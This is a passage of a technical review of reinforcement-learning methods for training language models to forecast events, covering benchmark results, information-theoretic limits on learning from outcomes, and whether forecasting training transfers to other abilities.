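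These comparisons don't show how much better the model became at picking the right answer, but a smaller experiment on 207 questions from The Guardian gives some idea. After training on 20,000 news questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and its Brier score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. A model with 22.4% accuracy that gave every answer the same, perfectly calibrated confidence would have scored only 0.050. So Qwen3-8B had also learned to be more confident in the answers that were more likely to be right.

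Chandak and colleagues also checked whether OpenForecaster's probabilities for events up to 2028 were consistent with each other. For instance, the chances of an event happening and not happening should add up to 100%. By one measure, average inconsistency across ten such checks fell by 15%, but it rose by 46% on the check for an event and its opposite. A forecaster with a coherent picture of the future shouldn't get worse at this check as its forecasts improve.

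All of these results are backtests, in which the outcomes were already known when the researchers ran the tests. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses, most claims that AI systems match the best people rest on backtests, and large live tests have not reliably reproduced them. Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026. Mantic outscored most professionals in a live tournament in autumn 2025, but it used models it hadn't trained for forecasting.

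### Training the search for evidence

A model given evidence prepared in advance can't look for what is missing or check what seems wrong. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) gave models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters short prepared summaries of the news and rewarded them for matching Polymarket's prices. All three improved and then stopped at about the same level. Levy concluded that the summaries, rather than the models, limited the results.

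One summary wrongly stated that a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already resolved "yes". The trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market price was below 1%.

Levy also let models look things up in versions of Wikipedia articles from before the forecast date, and rewarded them according to real outcomes. Every model ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes, but added in a later note that the experiments were weakened by their use of the division by the standard deviation. That division usually pushes forecasts towards 0 or 100%, so it doesn't obviously explain why the models settled on 50%.

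Later projects had more success training search and forecasting together. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The model could search the web, open pages and look up economic data. To stop it from finding the outcome, software blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the forecast, and had another model, Claude Haiku, inspect the rest.

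On 265 later questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, and three other commercial models did worse. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than all of them, though Afifi and colleagues present the result as beating the best available models. They had deliberately chosen questions on which the market was uncertain, and the models couldn't see the market price. The price itself, used as a forecast, scored 0.189. Giving the models the price improved their scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times as much as any effect of training.

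Training also reduced the model's attempted searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and colleagues regard this as a sign of discipline, but the model may have learned that searching yielded little. In one transcript, the trained model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. The filters rejected two pages it tried to open, so it reasoned about Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal and his 2024 campaign, as if he had not yet won. It answered 20%, and the question resolved to "no", which gave the forecast an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

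The AlphaBet project, by Ye and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Amazon, gives better evidence about what this kind of training teaches. They trained GLM-4.5-Air in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that lets a model search only the news available on a given date. The model forecast each event on several dates before the outcome, which turned 1,028 training events into 3,965 forecasting tasks, and it received a reward for each forecast. All the events came after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

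Ye and colleagues then ran backtests on events from March to May 2026. They calculated Brier scores by summing the squared errors over all possible outcomes, which gives higher scores than the ordinary method.

| Model | Forecast-Dojo (230 events) | FutureX (343 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained with OpenForecaster's method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
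| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts, made more than two weeks before the outcome. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because training didn't reward the model for writing notes that improved later forecasts. The best version of AlphaBet was still much less accurate than the market. On average, the probability it assigned to the actual outcome was about two thirds of the market's.

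Training with OpenForecaster's method made the model forecast worse on one of the two benchmarks. Ye and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't teach a model to search because it trains on prepared evidence. After training, the model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenForecaster's developers didn't design the method for a model that does its own research.

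In their most informative experiment, Ye and colleagues tested finding evidence separately from using it. They saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had found, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. The trained model's articles improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the untrained and trained models had the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. It also scored 0.035 better with no articles, which suggests that a good part of the gain came from more sensible default probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had received none of this training, got the best score in this test, 0.612, using the trained model's articles.

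*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) leaves outcomes out of the reward. Another language model grades each stage of the research on criteria such as the reliability of the sources and whether the evidence justifies each change in the forecast. The grader has no access to the outcome, so this is not prediction-optimised training. The method can use events whose outcomes are not yet known, but the forecaster may learn to meet the grader's standards of good reasoning even where they are wrong.

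The model, a version of Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, also had a tool for condensing its findings into a short record of its current forecast, evidence and open questions. It then continued from that record with the rest of the text cleared. On 229 ForecastBench questions, the finished system scored 0.151 on the ordinary Brier scale, compared with 0.198 for the untrained model. On 126 recent Polymarket questions, it scored 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the human benchmark.

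Chai and colleagues reported the score at each step for the Polymarket questions. The untrained model scored 0.221, and adding the condensing tool lowered this to 0.193. Training the model to imitate examples of research with the tool lowered it to 0.162, and reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO lowered it to 0.147. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came before reinforcement learning. A second version, trained with a newer algorithm called GRPO instead of PPO, reached only 0.160, hardly better than imitation alone.

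## How much a model can learn from real outcomes

The projects described so far trained models on from about a thousand events to 110,000 questions, and most improved the models' forecasts. This training can also build general reasoning only if the outcomes contain enough information to teach it.

### Information in one outcome

A yes/no outcome gives a forecaster at most one bit of information, and only if both answers had seemed equally likely. For a calibrated forecaster who gave the event a probability of p, the average is

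H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. A Brier score may look more informative, since it can be any number from 0 to 1. But once the model has given its forecast, only two scores are possible, so the score adds nothing to the outcome itself.

Text supplies far more information than outcomes do. Toby Ord estimates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that each token gives a model about 3 bits for most of pre-training. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used 10,000 Polymarket questions for training. At most one bit per outcome, their outcomes contain no more information than 3,300 tokens, or a few pages of text. With the paper's 100,000 automatically generated questions, the total is still less than 40,000 tokens, about half a short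 novel. Reinforcement learning also collects this information slowly, because the model writes out its reasoning before each reward. If it writes 10,000 tokens per reward, it gets at most 0.0001 bits per token.

Ord warns that these figures are upper limits, and that some information is more useful than other information. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps with the task, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely does. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, uses this difference to explain why reinforcement learning works so well in practice. The reward supplies very few bits, but all of them concern the task. A strong model may need only a few, since choosing one of 1,024 ways of reasoning it already has would take 10 bits. Learning a language from scratch would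 take far more, which is why pre-training has to come first.

Ord and the blog post differ on how much a few bits can achieve, but both predict narrow gains. Ord's example is a DeepMind system that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. Forecasting questions cover many more subjects than Go, which may help, but it also leaves fewer bits for each subject.

### How much of the score is luck

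The blog post's explanation depends on the reward being nearly all signal. In forecasting, much of it is luck. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, one forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.6. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster is ahead by 0.07. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster is behind by 0.13. The average advantage is

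0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

but the advantage on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √0.21, or about 0.0917. To tell the two forecasters apart at two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, a researcher needs

n = (2 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 336

independent questions of this kind. More generally, if the worse forecaster is off by d, the number is 16π(1 − π)/d², where π is the true probability. Halving the error to 5 percentage points raises it to 1,344 questions, and an error of 1 point takes 33,600.

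Little of an outcome's information is useful for this purpose. In the same example, the outcome carries 0.88 bits, but the better forecast's average advantage on the logarithmic score is only 0.03 bits.

This limit affects real comparisons. On 1,265 test questions in *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, the trained model's combined forecasts beat o1's Brier score by 0.011, a statistically significant difference, but another trained version's 0.010 improvement over o1 was not statistically significant.

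Mathematics problems don't involve this kind of luck. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a perfect system should always solve them, with 100% confidence. A model can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, but if every step is correct, the answer will be too. The model can also try the same problem many times, and each correct solution is some evidence that its reasoning was sound, whereas repeated forecasts of one event are all scored against the same outcome, which depends partly on chance.

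### Three difficulties and their proposed remedies

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that it is time to train forecasting models on a large scale. They also describe three difficulties that set forecasting apart from other tasks.

One limit is that outcomes are noisy and sparse. Nobody can know early in a close presidential campaign who will win, and the United States elects a president only once every four years. Elections in other countries provide more data, but their circumstances differ.

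Lee and colleagues suggest training partly on prediction-market prices, which are less noisy than outcomes. For example, a rocket launch might depend on an earlier engine test that has a 60% chance of success (all numbers here are invented). If the launch has an 80% chance of succeeding after a good test and a 30% chance after a failed one, its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. The price in a well-informed market would be 60% before the test and either 80% or 30% after it, while the outcome is always 100% or 0%. The standard deviation of the price after the test is half that of the outcome, so a quarter as many examples give an equally precise estimate of the overall probability.

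But a model that only copies the market can't learn to beat it, and the market may be wrong. If the opening price is off by 5 percentage points, the average outcome becomes more accurate than the price after about 96 similar events. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues likewise found that opening prices were best with few similar events and outcomes were best with many, while later prices were sometimes best in between. They therefore recommend combining prices and outcomes. Prices could also supply a training signal for questions that haven't resolved.

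Another difficulty is that most of history is useless for training because it precedes the model's knowledge cutoff. If a model remembers what happened, it has no reason to search for evidence or think about the question. One remedy is to ask about things the model is unlikely to remember, such as which of two research ideas later performed better on a benchmark. In work that Lee and colleagues describe, models without special training did no better than chance at this, while a model trained on 7,000 pairs of ideas from before its cutoff reached 77% accuracy on 1,500 pairs from after it. That is encouraging for one kind of question, but Lee and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such training improves forecasting in general.

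Their other remedy is to invent alternative histories. If a real rocket launch succeeded, a language model could write news reports of faults in the engine tests, and the model in training would have to predict that the launch fails. This would teach it to rely on the evidence it is given instead of its memory. However, an invented outcome adds no information about how often rockets with such faults really fail.

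The last difficulty is that the reward is too simple. A model can earn more by moving its forecast towards the correct extreme, 0 or 100%, even without a good reason. A proper scoring rule discourages this on new questions, but a model that sees the same question again can learn the answer. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used each question only once because a second pass caused severe overfitting. Repetition isn't always harmful, though. Bereket and Leskovec trained on the same gene experiments 16 times and still got well-calibrated forecasts for genes outside the training data.

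Lee and colleagues propose also rewarding the quality of the reasoning, and asking related questions about the same event. For a presidential election, the model might forecast who will lead the polls in October and whether two candidates will form an alliance, as well as the winner. One election then provides several outcomes, and a model that guessed the winner by luck will probably get some of the others wrong. But the answers are related, so a model learns less from five questions about one election than from five questions about different elections.

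### Whether the noise averages out

Supporters of forecasting training can reply that next-token prediction is noisy too. The next word may be a typo or an arbitrary choice, so training sometimes penalises a good prediction. Models still learn because the noise averages out over many examples.

The reply is correct in principle. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiment with invented data, the model trained without the standard-deviation division learned accurate probabilities from single outcomes alone. But the training set had about 500 questions for each probability the model had to learn. Real events don't come grouped by probability, and they differ from text in three ways that make averaging harder.

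There are far fewer questions about real outcomes to train on than tokens of text. Ord puts GPT-4's training data at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly 90 million times the 110,000 questions in the largest training set described here. Lee and colleagues think that markets, public databases and the web could supply well over 100,000 questions, and that economic databases alone could supply hundreds of thousands.

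Many of those questions would depend on each other. A recession changes unemployment, share prices and election results together, so a thousand questions about it may contain little more information than a few. If every pair of n questions has a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of just 0.05, the 336 questions needed to separate the two forecasters are worth 19, and no number of them is ever worth more than 20. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing questions that are as unrelated as possible. They also warn that a model trained only on an economic boom may forecast badly in a recession. Passages of text depend on each other too, but pre-training draws on writing from many periods about unrelated subjects.

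Real events also take time to happen, and backtests can use only events after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff was a year ago, no outcomes are available yet for two-year forecasts. Generating more questions from the news, as OpenForecaster's developers did, doesn't lengthen the period the questions cover.

### Irreducible uncertainty as a cap

More data can average out noise, but it can't make an unpredictable event predictable. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) measures how far forecasts can improve as

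F = H(Y) − H(Y | I)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty of someone who knows only how often each outcome occurs, and H(Y | I) is the uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of the available information I. Suppose a set of yes/no questions resolves "yes" half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If the best possible analysis always ends at 70% or 30%, the remaining uncertainty is 0.88 bits and F is 0.12. If it ends at 95% or 5%, F is 0.71. When F is close to zero, every method ends up with nearly the same score, and making the model more complex doesn't help.

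On the 70/30 questions, a forecaster who always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and a perfect analyst has one of 0.21, a difference of only 0.04. The reward for improving also shrinks as a forecaster gets closer to the limit. Reducing a typical error from 10 percentage points to 5 improves the score by 0.0075, while reducing it from 5 to 2.5 improves it by only 0.0019. Training therefore gives the smallest reward for the last, and possibly most difficult, improvements in reasoning.

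This limit depends on what the forecaster knows. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) studied why children who looked identical in the data had different lives, and describes three sources of irreducible error: events that happened after data collection ended, differences the researchers could have measured but didn't, and things they measured only in coarse categories. Better data would reduce error from the last two, and a model that can look for more evidence may also reduce it. The plateau that Levy found, for example, came from the news summaries, not the events.

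*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) adds that nobody can tell whether a forecaster has reached the limit, since someone may later find better information or a better method. Comparing forecasters can sometimes show that one hasn't reached it. In *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, for example, the Polymarket price beat the best trained model by 0.039, so someone with the traders' information could have avoided at least that much of the model's error.

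### Whether people are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think that forecasts of these events have a high irreducible error and that human forecasters are already close to it. They admit that their prediction needs to be more precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration. An AI system might beat people just by stating its confidence more accurately.

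Research on individual lives supports their view that social events are hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) describes a study that used detailed data gathered over many years to predict hundreds of life outcomes. The models often predicted poorly, and did little better than a simple procedure. The result applies to only one dataset, though, and models limited to survey answers can't look things up the way a human forecaster would. The study shows that extensive data may not be enough to predict well, but not that trained people already predict elections as well as possible.

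Prediction markets provide similar evidence. A 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves found that markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports results and 6% on film revenues. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches uncertain. On the sports questions, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than answering 50% every time. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat the same baseline by 0.13, so its mostly geopolitical questions are more predictable than sport.

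The post's author gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. The post estimates how far on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect score is 100. Comparisons with earlier advances, such as the improvement of chess programs after they overtook people, put the limit for AI at 56, 65 or 85. When a market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, AI systems at those limits would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average. The calculations are rough, and the author reports relying increasingly on AI. Even if they are right, an improvement of this size might be valuable to someone making a decision but would be a weak training signal.

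*The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, a commentary on forecasting tournaments, reports that AI systems have "vaulted up the leaderboards". These gains don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would fail to move clearly ahead of trained people, because AI could catch up with them without moving clearly ahead.

If people are already near the limit, forecasting training could still in principle produce a system that matches them, which is all that some definitions of AGI require. But two systems with very different general abilities might get almost the same forecasting score near the limit, so the reward would hardly distinguish between them.

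### Questions that might teach more

The most useful questions would reward good reasoning and leave little to luck. Harder questions don't necessarily do this, since a question can be hard because chance decides the answer. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, which someone who understood AI and economics deeply enough might be able to answer with near certainty. But a developer would have to wait until 2050 to use the answer for training.

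Open-ended questions can provide more information about each event than yes-or-no questions. With 16 equally likely answers, learning which is correct provides 4 bits. A reward that only marks the model's guess as right or wrong provides 0.34 bits on average, so much of the benefit depends on scoring the probabilities the model gives to all the answers. Lucky guesses are also rarer, because a model with no idea is right one time in 16 instead of one time in two. Open-ended questions let a developer train on more of what is predictable about an event, though they don't make the event more predictable.

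Conditional questions, such as whether unemployment will fall if the central bank cuts interest rates in March, come closer to testing whether a model understands causes. But they resolve only if the condition is met. If a rate cut has a 20% chance, the model learns nothing from about four in five such questions. And when the bank cuts rates, it usually has a reason, such as a weakening economy, that also affects unemployment, so a model could forecast these cases well without knowing what the cut itself would do.

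Experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter decides what to change. In the gene experiments that Bereket and Leskovec used, scientists disrupted one gene at a time and measured the effect on other genes. The results are noisy, but a laboratory can repeat an experiment, whereas nobody can repeat an election. Bereket and Leskovec suggest that training on experiments could teach models things that people have not yet written down. But gene experiments cover a much narrower range of subjects than the news.

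## Does forecasting training improve other abilities?

If prediction training contributes to general ability, a model trained to forecast should also improve at tasks it wasn't trained on. Other styles of forecasting question are the most similar to its training, while mathematics and programming are much less similar. On any of these tasks, the model may get more answers right, or only state its confidence more accurately.

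### Other kinds of forecasting question

Chandak and colleagues tested whether training on one question format helps with another. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on equally sized sets of yes/no questions from the prediction site Manifold, open-ended questions generated from Forbes articles, or half of each.

Training only on open-ended questions raised the model's Brier score on questions from The Guardian from −0.009 to 0.086, where higher is better. Yes/no training raised it only to 0.004, about a seventh of that improvement. The half-and-half mixture reached 0.065, nearly four fifths of the improvement, with half as many open-ended questions. Transfer also failed in the other direction, since training only on open-ended questions did not improve yes/no forecasts on Metaculus, while yes/no training and the mixture both did.

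This result counts against the hope that forecasting training teaches a model how the world works, because that knowledge should help in either format. But an open-ended question requires the model to think of the right name, whereas a yes/no question gives it the event and it only has to estimate the probability. The topics also differed, because Manifold has unusually many questions about its users' personal lives. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether format or subject matter blocked the transfer. Chandak and colleagues responded by adding 2,000 yes/no questions to OpenForecaster's training.

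*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its system uses 72 websites to write yes/no questions every evening about events due by the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. Three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, search the web and give probabilities. A day later the system looks up what happened and trains each model on its own forecasts, with the Brier score as the reward. The system issued 500 questions a day for eight days but typically discarded more than a third of each day's questions because it couldn't yet find the outcome, so each model learned from roughly 2,600 outcomes.

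Every daily version of the models answered the same 500 questions on the same day, and accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved with training. Han and colleagues then gave the models a harder benchmark for five days, with up to 50 questions a day. At most five a day were yes/no questions. The rest asked the models to choose among as many as 26 options or to predict a number, such as the price of pigs in China. All three models scored better overall after training, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

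The results may differ from OpenForecaster's because these models choose their own searches, while software selects the passages that OpenForecaster reads. A model that has learned to find the right page will do better whatever form the answer takes. That page could show the current price on a prediction market, since Han and colleagues did not block market sites. They list the effect of market prices as an open problem. A model that had mainly learned to look up these prices would improve across several answer formats without getting better at judging events.

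### Whether the forecasts agree with each other

OpenForecaster's training scored each question separately, so it never rewarded the model for giving consistent answers to related questions. Any improvement in consistency would therefore be modest transfer.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), measure the inconsistency of a model's forecasts by how much a trader could earn from it. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency. Those forecasts imply that 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and for one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. A trader who sells the model both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

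OpenForecaster's 15% improvement was on this measure. An appendix table in Chandak and colleagues' preprint gives that figure and 4% on a second, statistical measure, but the main text gives 44% and 19% for the same two measures. The ten checks in the table average out to the smaller figures, so the smaller figures are the ones to rely on. The abstract of the conference version, *Curating the Future*, claims better consistency but gives no percentage.

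On the trading measure, contradictions fell by 75% on the check for two events both happening and by 67% on the check for one event implying another. A model could produce much of this pattern, and the rise in contradictions between an event and its opposite, simply by lowering all its probabilities. Suppose it gives two events a 70% chance each and a 30% chance of both happening. That is contradictory, because two events that likely must both happen at least 40% of the time. If the model halves all three numbers, the contradiction disappears, since two events with a 35% chance each need never happen together. But if it halves the probabilities of an event and its opposite, from 50% each to 25% each, it creates a contradiction, because the two must add up to 100%.

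The training reward favoured caution, because it penalises confidence in wrong answers and Qwen3-8B got about four in five of the Guardian questions wrong before training. Some of the gain in consistency may therefore have come from caution, though this is only a guess from the pattern of results.

### Changes in the written reasoning

Chandak and colleagues also reproduce some of the model's reasoning at different points in training. One question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records on its exchange visitors. The articles supplied with the question described an earlier demand by Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem, which had a 72-hour deadline. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned that the deadlines didn't match but dismissed the difference, and the model answered "Kristi Noem" with 95% confidence. Partway through training, it gave the same answer with 70%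 confidence. Later, it correctly answered "Marco Rubio" with 70% confidence.

In this case the confidence improved first and the answer afterwards. But the decisive clue was in the background to the question, which mentioned that the Secretary of State issues such directives. The model had learned to read the question more carefully. That is useful in many tasks, though it has little to do with foresight. (It also wrote that Rubio was Secretary of State in 2024, which he wasn't.)

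In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) of Lightning Rod Labs measured changes in reasoning across a whole test set. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 4,972 questions about an index of supply disruption that covers 25 countries and 88 kinds of product. Each question was whether the index for one of these countries or products would rise the following month by more than one standard deviation of its past monthly changes.

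On 452 later questions, training lowered the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.079, where lower is better. A forecaster who always gave the historical rate of jumps would have scored 0.095, better than both the untrained model and GPT-5, which scored 0.120. Much of the improvement must have come from the model no longer overestimating the risk of a jump. But it also got better at identifying which cases were riskier. Of the tenth of questions that the trained model rated most likely to see a jump, 35% were followed by one, compared with 13% for the untrained model's top tenth.

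They then used an unnamed language model to check every piece of reasoning for six behaviours. The table shows the share of responses that contained each one.

| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to a base rate | 9% | 50% |
| Treats the index as a random process | 48% | 100% |
| States a forecasting model, such as a trend continuing | 25% | 96% |
| Links specific evidence to the outcome | 67% | 70% |
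| Combines several factors into a probability | 94% | 100% |
| Revises an intermediate estimate | 33% | 100% |

The average number of these behaviours per response rose from 2.76 to 5.17. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that the grader did not check whether the reasoning was correct or helped the forecast. They also describe the original model's reasoning as short, and longer reasoning has more room for every behaviour.

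The prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, so the reward for accurate forecasts evidently produced these habits. The largest changes were in statistical routines, which suit any question about whether an index will cross a threshold. Linking evidence to outcomes, the behaviour closest to understanding why disruptions happen, hardly changed.

One example shows the new habits. The index for waste and residues had just risen by 0.28, and the question was whether it would rise by more than 0.46 the next month. The original model wrote that such a jump "seems large" and answered 20%. The trained model calculated a probability of 35% if the recent trend continued and 16% if changes averaged zero, then took the news into account and answered 30%. Both calculations are correct, but the forecast depends mostly on which assumption is true, and the model had no evidence for choosing between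 them. Only about one in ten of the test questions resolved "yes", so 30% is not obviously a better forecast than 20%, despite the more elaborate reasoning.

The written reasoning of models tuned for forecasting may also not reflect the evidence behind their forecasts, according to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. In the paper's experiments with one such model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, probes of the model's internal activity gave substantially better calibrated forecasts. Training may have changed how the model explains its forecasts more than how it arrives at them.

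### Confidence and accuracy on general exams

Chandak and colleagues make the broadest claim of transfer. They tested OpenForecaster, without news articles, on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and MMLU-Pro. Its calibration improved on all three, though none involves predicting the future.

To see how much that shows, it helps to split the ordinary Brier score into three parts. Group a model's answers by the confidence it stated. Then

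Brier score = calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a)

where a is the share of all answers that are right. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the confidence stated for a group and the share of that group that is right. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's share of right answers and a, so it measures how well the model separates the answers it knows from those it doesn't.

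A model that answers half of an exam's questions correctly and reports 90% confidence every time has a calibration error of (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 and a resolution of 0. Its accuracy, a, is 0.5, so a(1 − a) is 0.25 and its Brier score is 0.16 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.41. If it learns to report 50% every time, its calibration error falls to 0 and its score improves to 0.25. If it can also divide its answers into two halves, one 80% correct and the other 20% correct, and it reports those figures, its resolution rises to 0.3² = 0.09. Its score then improves to 0.16, although it still answers only half of the questions correctly.

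To go from 0.41 to 0.25, the model only has to learn to be less confident. Forecasting is good practice for this because forecasters are often wrong. The further drop to 0.16 requires some ability to judge its own knowledge, and a gain in calibration alone doesn't show whether OpenForecaster achieved that drop.

The difference matters if the model is to answer "I do not know" when its confidence is below some threshold, such as 10%, as Chandak and colleagues suggest. A model that states the same confidence every time would answer every question or none. In an earlier version of the work, Chandak and colleagues reported that forecasting training reduced hallucinations on SimpleQA. That would be useful, but a model can make fewer false claims without knowing any more, by declining to answer.

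Chandak and colleagues claim much less about accuracy than about calibration. Their abstract and conclusion report transfer in calibration, while an appendix compares accuracy on general benchmarks before and after training. Accuracy on SimpleQA was unlikely to rise, since questions about recent news can hardly teach a model the facts needed to answer it. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond are better tests, because a model can answer some of their questions by reasoning.

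Even the calibration gain may not depend on forecasting. OpenForecaster's reward includes a proper scoring rule, and Chandak and colleagues note that Damani and others had already used an equivalent reward on short-answer questions in other fields. A model trained with this reward on trivia or mathematics might have become just as well calibrated on these exams. Without such a model for comparison, nobody can tell whether the gain came from the forecasting questions or the reward.

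### Transfer from mathematics, puzzles and games

Training on other narrow tasks has raised accuracy on distant ones, so large transfer from forecasting is not far-fetched.

The clearest case comes from *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026). A 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve logic puzzles, first from worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, with no mathematics in either stage. Before this training, it solved 16% of a set of very hard olympiad-style math problems at least once in 32 attempts. Afterward, it solved 36%. Because the puzzles and the math problems share no content, the paper attributes the transfer to abstract operations that both require.

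Training on mathematics can improve a model's programming. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on maths problems raised a model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming. An analysis of errors on a maths test suggests that the gains there reflected better reasoning, not just better formatting. Faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while correct solutions in the wrong format had been rare from the start. The analysis didn't cover programming, where formatting may have played a larger part.

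But the subject of the training hardly mattered. Training on questions from the web raised the HumanEval score by 25.7 points, and training on ordinary chat, with a reward model judging the responses, raised it by 23.8. If chat training improves programming as much as mathematics training does, most of the gain probably comes from bringing out an ability the model already had, rather than from mathematical skill carrying over to code. Rewards for predicting text seem to work the same way. A gain from forecasting training could also be explained this way unless it was larger than the gain from chat training.

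Wide transfer isn't guaranteed either. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) started from Qwen3-8B, as OpenForecaster did, and trained it on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Training the model to copy expert behaviour lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond by 6.9 points. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning roughly restored the original model's performance on science and mathematics but didn't clearly improve it. Only a variant designed to teach the model to criticise possible actions scored higher than the original on both.

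Training on a mixture of tasks seems to improve reasoning more than training on one kind. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), mathematics training accounted for most of the improvement on seven tests of general reasoning, and adding games improved the average further. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares training on mathematics with training on mathematics and code. According to the fitted curves, scores rose about a third faster with the mixture on a planning benchmark and about 70% faster on AIME 2024, a maths competition. So adding a second kind of training can help even with the first kind of task. Forecasting could plausibly be a useful addition, since it requires weighing incomplete and conflicting evidence, which puzzles and maths problems mostly don't.

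A model's earlier training affects how much it appears to gain from forecasting training. When Chandak and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their forecasting questions, its accuracy on the test set rose by 25 percentage points, and it overtook a Qwen3 model almost thirty times its size. They attribute this improvement partly to the model's poor starting point. Unlike Qwen3-8B, it had not been trained with reinforcement learning before. Some of the gain may reflect a general habit of reasoning before answering, which would also help in mathematics. If so, the Llama model should have improved at mathematics far more than OpenForecaster did.

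### The missing comparison

Showing that forecasting itself caused a gain would take several copies of the same model with the same amount of training on different things.

*GlyphBench* (2026) has a suitable design, though it studies text-based environments that resemble video games. It trains copies of Qwen3.5-4B on either games, mathematics or code, then tests them all on the same problems from Reasoning Gym, a separate collection of reasoning tasks, with the same limits on answer length. The mathematics copy trains on 100 hard problems with numerical answers that a program can check.

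For forecasting, the experiment would need at least these copies:

| Training | What the copy is for |
|---|---|
| Forecasting questions with real outcomes | The effect in question |
| The same yes/no questions with outcomes shuffled among them | Practice in reading articles and stating probabilities, with nothing to learn from events except the base rate |
| Maths problems, with a reward for accurate confidence | Whether a proper scoring rule is enough to improve calibration |
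| Half forecasting, half mathematics | Whether forecasting adds anything to the training developers already use |
| Chat, judged by a reward model | The gain that almost any reinforcement learning brings |

"The same amount of training" should mean the same amount of computation, not the same number of questions, because forecasting prompts contain long news passages and each maths problem may need a long solution. The tests should be very different from all five kinds of training, and could include programming, planning, logic puzzles and household tasks. Researchers should report accuracy, calibration and resolution separately for each test.

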